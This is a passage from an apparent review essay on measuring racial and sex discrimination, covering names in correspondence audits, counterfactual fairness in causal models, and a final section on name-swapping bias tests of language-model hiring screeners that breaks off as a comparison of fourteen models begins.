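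Class also affects whether people perceive race from a name. Michael Gaddis (2017) chose names from New York birth records, which include the mother's education, according to Contexts' *Black Names Aren't That Simple*. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that people associated a name less strongly with a racial group if it was popular among that group's highly educated mothers. Gaddis measured only the race people perceived, as *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) points out, but his result is sometimes cited as evidence that names signal class.

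Even the best names fail with some people. In the 2021 surveys, 89 percent of respondents took Lakisha Jackson to be Black, the highest share for any Black name. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) notes that a weak signal pushes the measured callback gap towards zero. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, sets out the correction:

effect where the name changes perceived race = effect of the name on the decision ÷ effect of the name on perceived race

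If using a Black name instead of a white one raised the share of employers who perceived the applicant as Black by 80 percentage points, the 2.1-point callback gap at large US companies would be corrected to 2.1 ÷ 0.8, or about 2.6 points. The correction assumes that no employer would take the Black name for white and the white name for Black, and that employers who would perceive the same race under both names infer nothing else from them. The second assumption is doubtful, since an employer who takes both Emily and Lakisha to be white may still think that Lakisha is poorer. Most researchers can't make this correction because they measure perceived race in a separate group of people, if at all.

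Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is that names signal more than race. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) uses an audit study to defend the assumption that people respond to the race a name suggests and not to something else. Gaddis (2023) calls the problem severe in *Signaling Class* and recommends choosing names more carefully.

### Varying race and income separately

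An experimenter can also state the income that a name might otherwise suggest. In a factorial design, the experimenter randomly assigns several characteristics at once, so every combination occurs. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) develops statistical methods for such designs and uses them to study access to lawyers. It cites a 2020 audit by Brian Libgober that varied signals of race, sex and income.

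Suppose a researcher emails lawyers and gets these reply rates:

| | Sender mentions a high income | Sender mentions a low income |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 60% | 40% |
| Black name | 56% | 36% |

A Black name lowers the reply rate by 4 percentage points at either income. If the emails leave income out, lawyers might assume that half of the white senders but only a quarter of the Black ones have high incomes. They would then reply to 50 percent of the white senders and 41 percent of the Black ones, a gap of 9 points. The factorial experiment shows that 5 of those points come from assumptions about income.

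It does not show whether the 5 points belong in a measure of racial discrimination. If lawyers assume that Black people are poorer, the assumption hurts every Black sender and is ordinary statistical discrimination. If they assume that people called Lakisha are poorer, a Black woman called Emily would escape it. Stating the sender's income removes both assumptions, as does choosing Black and white names that people associate with the same income. A researcher who wants to remove only the second has no clean way to do so because, as Leavitt notes, researchers cannot observe the order in which someone infers race and other traits from a name.

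### Whether race can be a cause

The difficulty is partly about what race is. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. Greiner and Rubin responded by proposing to vary the race that a decision-maker perceives, which doesn't require changing anyone's race. Their proposal doesn't settle what people perceive when they perceive race.

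Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name. An experimenter can change one of these elements and hold the others fixed. This makes the experiment easy to define, but it measures the effect of a name or an accent, and these separate effects need not add up to the effect of being Black.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that race is not a surface trait that an experimenter can switch while the person otherwise stays the same. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white make-up to see how New Yorkers would treat him. Slavery, segregation and other practices created racial categories, she argues, and their history shapes how people interpret everything else about a person. In her view,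 calling something discrimination both describes and condemns it, so researchers cannot detect discrimination without a moral theory of how people ought to treat one another given what race is.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) uses the example of prosecutors to illustrate how making two case files match in one respect can make the suspects differ in another. Suppose two files record an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and differ only in the suspect's race. A prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising but not the Black suspect's. A clean record may also seem more impressive for the Black suspect, who has faced a higher risk of arrest.

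They conclude that choosing what to hold fixed is a moral decision that researchers present as a statistical one. They criticise Gaebler and colleagues for concluding from similar charging rates that race had little effect on prosecutors. Equal charging rates for people with equal criminal records would not show fair treatment if prosecutors ought to read those records in light of the heavier policing of Black people.

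This is a strong objection to the phrase "all else equal", but a weaker one to the experiments. Even if changing the name changes what the file means, whether a prosecutor would have charged the same suspect under a different name is still a factual question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, and ask them to state and defend their assumptions about race and fair treatment.

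Mossé and colleagues try to treat race as a cause while accepting that society constructs it. The difficulty is modularity, the requirement that one can change a cause in a model without also directly changing the model's other variables. If names and schooling are part of what makes up race, changing race means changing at least one of them too. Mossé and colleagues respond by comparing race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. These explanations are compatible, since red is a coarser description of the same colour. They likewise treat race as a coarse description of many finer facts, and place it in a separate, higher-level model. An "alignment" specifies which combinations of finer facts count as which race. The higher-level model is sound if changing the finer facts and then translating the result into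 its terms gives the same answer as changing race directly.

The bird satisfies this condition because it treats all reds alike. Employers may not treat every way of being Black alike, and if an applicant loses 2 points when the name changes but 6 when both the name and school change, "the effect of race" has no single value. The framework allows for approximate versions of the condition, but a researcher must still decide which facts belong in the alignment, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this takes moral judgement. Their reply therefore refutes the claim that causal models cannot represent race at all, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's demand for explicit moral assumptions still applies.

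### Two effects from one experiment

Leavitt gives researchers a way to act on that demand. He argues that both sides have wrongly assumed that measuring an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. In his example, a prosecutor reads files that state a suspect's race, neighbourhood and criminal record. The table adapts one of his designs, in which the file of a suspect from a better-off area with no record has a 1 in 4 chance of being marked Black, and the file of a suspect from a poor area with a long record has a 3 in 4 chance. The charging rates are invented.

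| File | Charged if marked white | Charged if marked Black | Share of white files | Share of Black files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off area, no record | 30% | 32% | 75% | 25% |
| Poor area, long record | 60% | 66% | 25% | 75% |

The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white suspects with the same file and then averages:

Σ share(*v*) × [*Y*(Black, *v*) − *Y*(white, *v*)]

where *v* is the kind of file, *Y* is the average charging rate, and share(*v*) is a weight that applies to both races. With equal weights, the effect is the average of 2 and 6, or 4 percentage points.

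The within-race effect gives each race its own weights:

Σ share among Black(*v*) × *Y*(Black, *v*) − Σ share among white(*v*) × *Y*(white, *v*)

Prosecutors charge 57.5 percent of suspects whose files are typical of Black suspects and marked Black, and 37.5 percent of suspects whose files are typical of white suspects and marked white. The within-race effect is 20 points.

A single experiment can recover both numbers. The researcher estimates the charging rate for each of the four combinations of race and file, then weights the rates to suit the question. The chance of receiving a given combination must be the same for every prosecutor. If prosecutors in heavily policed districts received more files marked Black and were also quicker to charge, the comparison would mix the effects of the files with differences between prosecutors. But race does not have to be unrelated to the criminal record.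 Leavitt's main point is that researchers have called both kinds of relationship "confounding", and so have treated a choice about what to measure as a statistical requirement.

Measuring the all-else-equal effect can also mean comparing unusual people. A French experiment by Claire Adida and colleagues (2010) compared Muslim and Christian job applicants who were all of Senegalese origin. This isolated the effect of religion, but public debate in France is mostly about Muslims whose families came from North Africa and Christians whose families came from Europe.

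The within-race effect also has a drawback, which is that it can be large even when prosecutors ignore race. If they charged everyone at the rates in the white column, the all-else-equal effect would be zero, but the within-race effect would still be 15 points because the Black files more often contain long records. Leavitt is right that this effect is causal, since it concerns how the same prosecutors would respond to different files. But it is not evidence of disparate treatment, and it resembles disparate impact only if prosecutors have no good reason to consider the record.

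A researcher can account for such reasons by measuring a mixed effect, which holds some traits fixed and lets others vary with race. Health researchers already compare Black and white patients with the same health without adjusting for differences in income, because the US Institute of Medicine does not count differences in care that reflect patients' needs or preferences as disparities. In the charging example, a researcher could hold the criminal record fixed and let the neighbourhood vary.

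### Campaign speeches in Spanish

Leavitt applied the two effects to an experiment by Marques Zárate and colleagues (2024), in which Hispanic adults listened to a campaign speech by an invented politician. The researchers introduced him as either Josh Martin, who is white, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken in an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded every version. The researchers combined listeners' answers about trust, liking and voting into a rating from 0 to 1.

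To find out how real candidates speak, Leavitt used data on US House candidates who ran advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018.

| Candidate | Rating, American accent | Rating, native accent | Real candidates with an American accent | Real candidates with a native accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 96% | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 17% | 83% |

With accent held equal, listeners rated the two candidates almost identically, and the all-else-equal effect was −0.01 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). When each candidate was weighted towards the accent typical of his group, Martínez scored about 0.60 and Martin about 0.50, a within-race effect of 0.10 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates under the within-race definition but show no preference under the all-else-equal definition.

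The arithmetic is correct, but the within-race result comes entirely from the accent. Listeners rewarded native Spanish just as much when Josh Martin spoke it. The result can be called a preference for Hispanic candidates only if speaking native Spanish is part of being a Hispanic candidate. Leavitt wants researchers to state that assumption openly.

The contrast also depends on leaving out the English speeches. When the politician spoke only English, the name and label changed the share of listeners who perceived him as Hispanic by 86 percentage points. Among the listeners whose perception changed, ratings rose by 0.14 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.20). With the same English speech, ratings of Martínez and Martin therefore differed by about 0.12 (0.86 × 0.14), so an all-else-equal comparison does show a preference in this case.

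The experiment also supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people do not perceive race separately from everything else. Only 8 percent of listeners thought Josh Martin was Hispanic when he spoke English, but 35 percent thought so when he spoke Spanish with a native accent, even though the introduction had called him white.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

Leavitt's weights describe how traits differ between groups, not why. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, look for differences that earlier discrimination has caused. Direct discrimination, in their terms, is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people whose files are the same. Systemic discrimination is a difference that arises because discrimination elsewhere has changed the files. Together they make up total discrimination:

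total = direct + systemic

Suppose the Black and white suspects in the charging example behaved alike, and their records and neighbourhoods differ only because police and landlords discriminated. Then the whole 20-point gap is discrimination. Prosecutors charge Black suspects more often than white suspects with the same kind of file, by 2 points for one kind and 6 points for the other. This direct discrimination averages 5 points over Black suspects' files, and the remaining 15 points are systemic. Averaging over white suspects' files instead gives 3 direct points and 17 systemic ones, and both splits are valid, as in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

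The total depends on the stage at which the researcher starts measuring. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024) imagine doctors who use nurses' notes to decide whom to screen for cancer. One economist gives the doctors identical notes for Black and white patients and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. Another has Black and white patients tell the nurses identical histories and finds that doctors recommend screening slightly less often for Black patients, because the nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious terms. Both findings are correct, because the first covers only the doctors' decisions, while the second also includes the effect of race on the nurses' notes. Counterfactual fairness requires a similar choice about which facts may change along with race.

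Bohren, Hull and Imas propose measuring the systemic part with an iterated audit, which tests an earlier decision, a later one, and the link between them. They sent fictitious applications to car-related companies, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points, or 90 percent, higher for white names than for Black names. One previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points on average, and the racial gap among experienced applicants was only 4 points.

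An ordinary correspondence study of experienced applicants would measure the 4 points but miss the people who never got a first job. To estimate how many people it would miss, Bohren, Hull and Imas counted local vacancies and asked hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job. They estimated that about half of the total discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic.

The racial gap in getting a first job depends on the number of vacancies. The callback figures imply rates of about 27 percent for inexperienced white applicants and 14 percent for inexperienced Black applicants. If half of all callbacks led to a job, the gap would be about 6 percentage points with one vacancy to apply for and 24 points with ten. With fifty, it would fall to 2 points because nearly everyone would find a job. Consistent with this, Bohren, Hull and Imas found that systemic discrimination was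 greatest in places with a moderate number of vacancies.

Their estimate of one half is less direct than a callback gap, because nobody followed the same applicants from one job to the next. It also comes from an industry they chose for its high level of discrimination. Still, they found that a first job helps so much that the systemic part is hard to dismiss. The systemic part also changes who is responsible, because a company that prefers experienced applicants of any race may be treating everyone alike. The most effective remedy would then be to stop discrimination in hiring for first jobs.

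When the traits are too complex to measure one by one, the researchers build them into the applications instead. Imas (2023), in *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*, describes an early version in which 208 hiring managers rated résumés from three sets:

- Set A had white names and the work experience typical of white applicants.
- Set B had Black names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C had Black names and the experience that Black applicants would have after earlier discrimination, based on the results of Pager's Milwaukee audit.

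Comparing A with B measures direct discrimination, comparing B with C measures systemic discrimination, and comparing A with C measures the total. In Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), a working paper they later revised, the total was about a fifth of a standard deviation in the ratings, and almost all of it was systemic. The managers gave lower ratings to the weaker work histories even though the researchers had told them that discrimination had caused the difference. But people who know they are in a study may hide a preference for white names, which would make direct discrimination look smaller than it is.

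A later experiment used the same design for sex and recommendation letters. A language model wrote letters for fictitious applicants, and described men and women differently even when their résumés were alike. Hiring managers assigned a 21 percent higher wage to applicants with male names and letters written for men than to applicants with female names and letters written for women. When the women had the men's letters, the difference was no longer significant. This may help explain why correspondence studies find no average penalty for women, since they give men and women equivalent applications. How much it explains depends on whether human referees describe women as the language model did. Earlier research has found that human referees also use different language for men and women, but this experiment did not test how managers respond to human-written letters.

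## Counterfactual tests built on causal models

The simplest test of a scoring algorithm is an attribute swap. The researcher runs the algorithm on an applicant's file, changes only the recorded race from Black to white, runs it again and compares the two outputs. This reveals both potential outcomes for the same applicant, which no study of human decisions can do because a person such as a loan officer decides on each applicant only once.

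A program that does not use race as an input automatically passes a test that swaps the recorded race, even if it relies on a neighbourhood or credit score that race has influenced. *CAFP* (2026) proposes running a model under both values of the attribute and averaging the predictions. The averaged model also passes every swap, because the average is the same whichever value is recorded, but it still uses any other inputs that race has influenced.

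### Counterfactual fairness in three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a more demanding test. A person's prediction must stay the same in a modelled world where the person belonged to another group and everything that membership causes had changed too. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, X is the rest of the file, and U stands for background factors that the attribute doesn't affect. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value. Both sides describe the same real person, whose record is x and a.

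Checking this requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 600, and a researcher believes that

score = 650 − 40A + U

where A is 1 for a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The lender refuses an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 590. The test has three steps:

1. Abduction works out the applicant's background factors from the record. Since 590 = 650 − 40 + U, U is −20.
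2. Action sets A to 0 and leaves U alone.
3. Prediction recalculates the score, which becomes 650 − 20 = 630, and applies the lender's rule to it.

The lender refuses this applicant at the actual score of 590 but would approve them at the counterfactual score of 630, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. An attribute swap does not detect this because it leaves the score at 590.

The lender could make its rule counterfactually fair by requiring a score of 600 from group 0 and 560 from group 1, which cancels the 40 points. But the rule would then fail the attribute swap, since an application with a score of 590 would be approved if A = 1 and refused if A = 0. No sensible rule based on this score can pass both tests.

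Kusner and colleagues give an example in which using race seems reasonable. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge members of this group. If it also knows each driver's race, it can work out how much a red car indicates about that driver's aggression. In a linear version of the example, a regression on colour alone is not counterfactually fair, but a regression on colour and race is.

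They also tried the test on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance-test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that an unobserved trait, knowledge, affects all three and is unrelated to race or sex. Under this model, changing a student's race shifted the ordinary predictions, but changing sex had little effect. Predicting from the inferred knowledge alone increased the typical error by about 6 percent. These results don't show that ordinary predictions were unfair to real students, because the researchers generated both the factual and counterfactual records from their assumed model.

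*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two summary measures: the share of refusals that become approvals in the counterfactual world, and the share of approvals that become refusals. Opposite biases, which can cancel out in an average effect, would make both shares large.

### Allowing some paths and forbidding others

Under counterfactual fairness, the attribute may not affect the decision through any causal path, which can be too strict. In the Berkeley admissions data, sex may have influenced which department people applied to. Kusner and colleagues suggest that someone who regards the choice of department as free could accept its effect on admissions and object only to an effect of sex within departments.

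Path-specific tests formalise such judgements by allowing some mediators and forbidding others. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) and Silvia Chiappa (2019) developed versions of these tests. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) write in *Mutatis Mutandis* that Niki Kilbertus and colleagues were the first to express direct, indirect and proxy discrimination in structural causal models, and that Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim later tried to unify the different kinds in one general framework.

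Suppose that in the credit example, 32 of the 40 points are due to group 1's higher debt and the other 8 to its shorter credit histories. The researcher changes the applicant's group only along the forbidden paths.

| Forbidden paths | Counterfactual score | Lender's decision | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and credit history | 630 | Approve | Fails |
| Debt only | 622 | Approve | Fails |
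| Credit history only | 598 | Refuse | Passes |

A researcher who considers debt, but not a short credit history, a legitimate reason for a lower score will conclude that the lender did not discriminate. The researcher cannot determine from the loan file whether this view of debt and credit history is right.

The calculation is harder when paths share a variable. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college where race affects educational opportunities, opportunities affect academic preparation, and both opportunities and preparation affect test scores. The college may accept the influence of preparation but object to opportunities that raise scores without improving preparation, such as coaching for the test. To test the direct path from opportunities to scores, a researcher recalculates the applicant's score using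 the opportunities they would have had if they were of another race, but the preparation they actually have, and checks whether the college would make the same decision.

### The same split in a pay gap

Direct and indirect effects also give the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition a causal meaning. In the earlier firm, men earned $24 an hour with 12 years of experience on average, and women earned $17 with 8 years. The causal version needs one further number, which is what men would earn with women's experience. On the men's pay scale this is $12 + 8 × $1 = $20. The $7 gap then splits into

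- an indirect effect through experience, 24 − 20 = $4
- a direct effect, 20 − 17 = $3

These are the explained and unexplained parts of the decomposition. *Gender Differences in Wage Expectations* (Fernandes, Huber and Vaccaro, 2020) shows that the same match holds in general under two conditions.

The match requires that no other factor confounds the relationships between sex, experience and pay. The men's wage equation then predicts what men would earn at any level of experience. Pay must also rise in a straight line with experience, so that average experience is enough to calculate average pay.

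Suppose instead that able men stay longer and earn more, and that a year of experience itself adds only $0.75 to a man's pay. Giving men women's experience would then lower their pay by $3, so the true indirect effect is $3 and the direct effect is $4. The decomposition would still report $4 for the indirect effect and $3 for the direct effect.

Even without confounding, the direct effect is only the part of the total effect that doesn't pass through recorded mediators. In the earlier example, it would include the premium for night shifts. Fernandes and colleagues surveyed students at two Swiss institutions and found that men's expected earnings on graduation were about 10 percent higher than women's. A direct effect of gender generally remained after they accounted for career and family plans. This effect could include the influence of unmeasured personality traits, and they acknowledge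 that their controls may not remove all confounding.

The decomposition can also be interpreted causally without changing anyone's sex. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) treats it as the result of changing the explanatory variables. In the example, giving women the same distribution of experience as men would raise their average pay by 4 × $0.75 = $3. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) uses related effects to study the gender pay gap in western Germany. This interpretation still assumes that experience has the estimated effect on pay, but a training or childcare programme could test that assumption.

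### Choosing whom to compare

Courts often want to know whether other people like the complainant received the same treatment. Situation testing, which takes its name from a legal tool, looks for such people in existing records. For a woman whom a lender refused, the researcher finds the *k* women and the *k* men whose files most resemble hers, and calculates

Δp = share of the women refused − share of the men refused

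If the lender refused 9 of 15 women and 2 of 15 men, the difference in refusal rates is 47 percentage points, with a lower 95 percent confidence limit of about 21 points. The researcher would report possible discrimination.

This method, like an attribute swap, keeps the complainant's other traits fixed. Álvarez and Ruggieri illustrate the alternative with a university that grants tenure according to the number of publications. It turns down Clara and Mike, who each have 12 papers. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood often leaves researchers less time to write. If she would otherwise have published 18 papers, Vincent, who has 18 papers and received tenure, may be a better comparator than Mike. Álvarez and Ruggieri don't claim that either comparator is always right. Their proposal responds to Kohler-Hausmann's objection that one cannot change race and leave the rest of a person's life untouched,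 although they defend the causal modelling that she distrusts.

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) turns the second kind of comparison into a statistical test. The women in the test still resemble the complainant, but the men resemble her male counterpart, the man she would have been according to a causal model. In the paper's loan example, a woman earns $35,000 and has less than $8,000 in the bank. The model gives her male counterpart a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The lender approves applicants whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. The counterpart's total is about $120,000, so the lender would refuse him too.

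They then simulated 5,000 applicants, including 1,712 women whose salaries and balances the simulation had reduced because of their sex. The lender's rule ignored sex. With groups of 15, the methods flagged very different numbers of women:

| Method | Women flagged |
|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 (3%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (17%) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (22%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, including the woman and her counterpart | 420 (25%) |

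The 55 cases come from imperfect matching. They cannot be disparate treatment, because the rule produces the same decision for identical files. In these cases, the matched women's average salary and balance add up to about $224,800 under the lender's formula, just below the cutoff, and the matched men's to about $227,900, just above it. The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for this mismatch.

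The counterfactual methods flag more women because they count the reductions in salary and balance that the simulation imposed. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their test for indirect discrimination under European Union law, in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Their test is much closer to a disparate impact test than to a disparate treatment test.

They also argue that their test reveals discrimination by counterfactually fair rules, because it examines borderline cases around the complainant. The five examples they list don't support this well. In each, the lender approved every man in the comparison group, including the woman's own counterpart. If the lender had refused her, counterfactual fairness would have flagged the case. The lender must therefore have approved her, though other women like her may have a complaint.

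*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) goes back to matching because accurate causal graphs are hard to build. It pairs credit applicants of similar merit and checks whether explanations of the model's decisions are consistent across groups. This method doesn't need a graph, but it still requires a judgement about which factors may justify a decision. Matching applicants on debt, for instance, treats debt as a legitimate reason for refusal.

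### What the model has to get right

The verdict on the applicant with a score of 590 depends on the 40 in the equation. Researchers usually estimate this number from the gap between the groups' average scores. That gap equals the effect of the attribute only if the causal graph is correct, no hidden factor influences both group membership and scores, and the groups do not differ in who applies. Suppose the bank advertises mainly to wealthy members of group 0, and this accounts for 35 of the 40 points. The true effect is then 5 points, so the applicant's counterfactual score is 595 and the bank would still refuse the applicant. The verdict changes if the true effect is below 10 points.

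The equation also assumes that each person has the same U in both worlds, so someone 20 points below average in one group would be 20 points below average in the other. But people might have a different U in each world, because different things would have happened to them. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, points out that no experiment can distinguish such models, since no one can observe both values for the same person. Quantities that combine facts about one person from worlds that cannot both exist are called cross-world quantities.

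Suppose U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. If each person has the same U in both worlds, the applicant would certainly have scored above 600 as a member of group 0. If the two values are unrelated, the chance is 84 percent, the same as for anyone in group 0. The average effect is 40 points in both cases. Correspondence studies therefore don't need an assumption about how the two values are related, because they estimate an average effect rather than what would have happened to a particular applicant.

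Kusner and colleagues accept that structural equations are generally impossible to falsify and describe the untestable parts of a model as conjectures. Conjectures may be acceptable for designing a cautious algorithm, but they are a weak basis for telling a particular person that a lender discriminated against them.

### Whether the test reduces to equal acceptance rates

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that much of this modelling is unnecessary. Demographic parity means that predictions have the same distribution in every group, which for a lender means equal approval rates.

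Their argument is partly sound, because a rule that depends only on background factors unrelated to group membership must approve both groups at the same rate. In the credit example, a single cutoff of 600 approves 84 percent of group 0 and 58 percent of group 1. These unequal rates show that the rule fails the test, so no calculation for individual applicants is needed.

The converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, is more doubtful. To prove it, Rosenblatt and Witter take any prediction that satisfies demographic parity and define the prediction itself as the background factor U. By definition, changing the attribute then doesn't change the prediction. Silva, who co-wrote the original 2017 paper, objects that calling the prediction a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. The lender with cutoffs of 600 and 560 satisfies demographic parity because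 it approves 84 percent of each group. But if a person's U in one world is unrelated to their U in the other, the applicant with a score of 590 gets a loan now and would have had a 16 percent chance of refusal as a member of group 0, so the rule is not counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter's result applies when a researcher is free to choose the causal model. They acknowledge that once the model is specified, demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness, so the two standards are not equivalent. The result is still a useful warning to regulators, because a lender with equal approval rates can always find a causal model under which it passes a test of counterfactual fairness.

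*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) obtains a narrower equivalence by redrawing people's luck in the counterfactual world instead of carrying it over. A pupil whose noisy neighbour disrupted her homework, for example, need not have the same neighbour in that world. Under the paper's model, counterfactual fairness requires equal distributions of predictions among people who share a quantity that the researcher can recover from their data. This makes the condition easier to enforce, but it no longer concerns what would have happened to the same person with the same luck. Silva notes that path-specific tests have no simple connection to demographic parity.

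### When only a lottery passes

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more damaging problem: counterfactual fairness can prevent a college from selecting applicants by test score. Suppose a college sees only race and test scores, and the highest chance of admission it gives anyone is 90 percent. Under counterfactual fairness, applicants with this chance must also have a 90 percent chance, on average, across the scores they might have obtained as members of the other group. Since no score carries a higher chance, each of those scores must carry exactly 90 percent. If these applicants might have obtained any score, everyone in the other group has a 90 percent chance. The same argument in reverse gives everyone in the first group that chance too, so the college has to admit people by lottery. If it also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it could select by age but still not by test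 score.

The argument fails when changing race moves every score by the same amount. This happens in the credit example, so cutoffs 40 points apart are counterfactually fair there. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard this as the exception, and it does seem unlikely that disadvantage lowers everyone's score by exactly 40 points.

They also prove that for almost every possible population, policies that satisfy path-specific fairness or several other causal definitions of fairness are worse than some alternative for everyone who values both academic success and diversity. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, a different policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class than each of the causally fair policies.

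Silva separates predictions from decisions. Counterfactual fairness limits the information used in a prediction, and a college can then pursue diversity or other goals when deciding whom to admit. This answers part of the objection about outcomes, but not the lottery argument, which applies equally to a prediction calculated only from race and test scores.

If only a lottery can pass a counterfactual test, a lender's failure is almost no evidence of discrimination. Measuring the size of the failure is more useful. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses the distance between the probabilities a model predicts for the factual and counterfactual records, with zero as perfect fairness.

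### Real risks and disputed worlds

A counterfactually fair prediction can also ignore a real risk. Silva imagines a business owner whose local customers are prejudiced against her ethnic group. Their prejudice makes her business more likely to fail, and a lender that ignores this may leave her with debts she can't repay. He suggests screening out extreme cases with ordinary predictions and sharing the cost of failures through government or charity funds or tax incentives for banks. His proposal concerns who should pay for discrimination by customers. A lender could fail the test even if it treated the owner the same as anyone else with the same risk.

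Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether the counterfactual world makes sense. They argue that changing someone's race in a model seems to require treating race as a biological attribute, a view they reject, while keeping everything else about the person the same. Keeping everything else the same describes an attribute swap better than it describes counterfactual fairness, which lets everything that race causes change too. As for changing race itself, Kusner and colleagues had argued in 2017 that this is shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible on its own, and that experiments already vary one of them, perceived race. Kasirzadeh and Smart disagree because people have no shared view of what they perceive as race, so researchers would first have to specify it.

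A harder objection to answer is that many imaginary worlds differ from ours in an applicant's race, and the modeller's viewpoint influences which one seems close enough to use. Two modellers who disagree about whether debt is a consequence of race can reach opposite verdicts on the same refusal. Kasirzadeh and Smart, who raise this objection, recommend that designers state what they take race to be, whom they consulted and why they held particular traits fixed. Alvarez and Ruggieri similarly describe a causal model as an agreed view of the problem, which need not be the only correct one.

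Much recent work tries to do without such an agreement. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that full causal graphs are rarely available and describes methods that need only part of a graph or none. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* uses a language model to rewrite people's records for the counterfactual world, then checks the changes against a graph that an algorithm has learned from the data. It treats a match with that graph as a practical proxy, not as evidence of exact causal effects. This caution is necessary because even a correct graph does not determine how a person's luck in one world relates to their luck in the other. Both versions of the credit example have the same graph and produce the same records, so no algorithm could tell from the records which version is true.

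## Name-swapping tests on language models

Some hiring platforms now screen and summarise applications with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to respond in ordinary language. Researchers can test such a model much as a correspondence study tests an employer. They put a white-sounding name on one copy of a résumé and a Black-sounding name on another, and ask the model about each.

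Changing the name on a résumé is an attribute swap that changes a signal of race. *AgentFairBench* correctly distinguishes this from counterfactual fairness, since the rest of the résumé stays the same. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, instead describe such résumé pairs as a realisation of counterfactual fairness.

### What is easier with a language model

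A language model can process each résumé with no record of the other, so the two can be identical except for the name without revealing the test. As in any attribute swap, the researcher sees both potential outcomes for one application. The test is also cheap and takes up no employer's time, so researchers can run tens of thousands of pairs.

Answers can still differ by chance, because a language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. If a model answers yes to a certain résumé 60 percent of the time, whatever the name, two requests will produce different answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A researcher who sends only one pair could mistake this for an effect of the name. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model choose the most likely word every time, but even this does not guarantee identical answers, as Vohra and Ravikiran point out in *The Audit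 Decides the Verdict* (2026). It is safer to repeat each request and check whether answers differ more between names than between repeats.

Comparing the differences between names with the differences between repeated runs can also mislead. *AgentFairBench* scores each profile under names from six groups. An early draft divided the range of the six scores by the difference between two repeats, got about 2.4, and treated this as a substantial disparity. But if scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, two repeats differ by 1.13 points on average and the highest and lowest of six scores differ by 2.53, so the ratio is about 2.25 even when names make no difference. The corrected analysis found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of the chance variation, with white male names scoring lowest.

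### Fourteen models compared

The largest comparison of models copies Kline and colleagues' experiment on 108 US companies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of fictitious applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair differed only in name. Fourteen models each judged all 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows six of the models.

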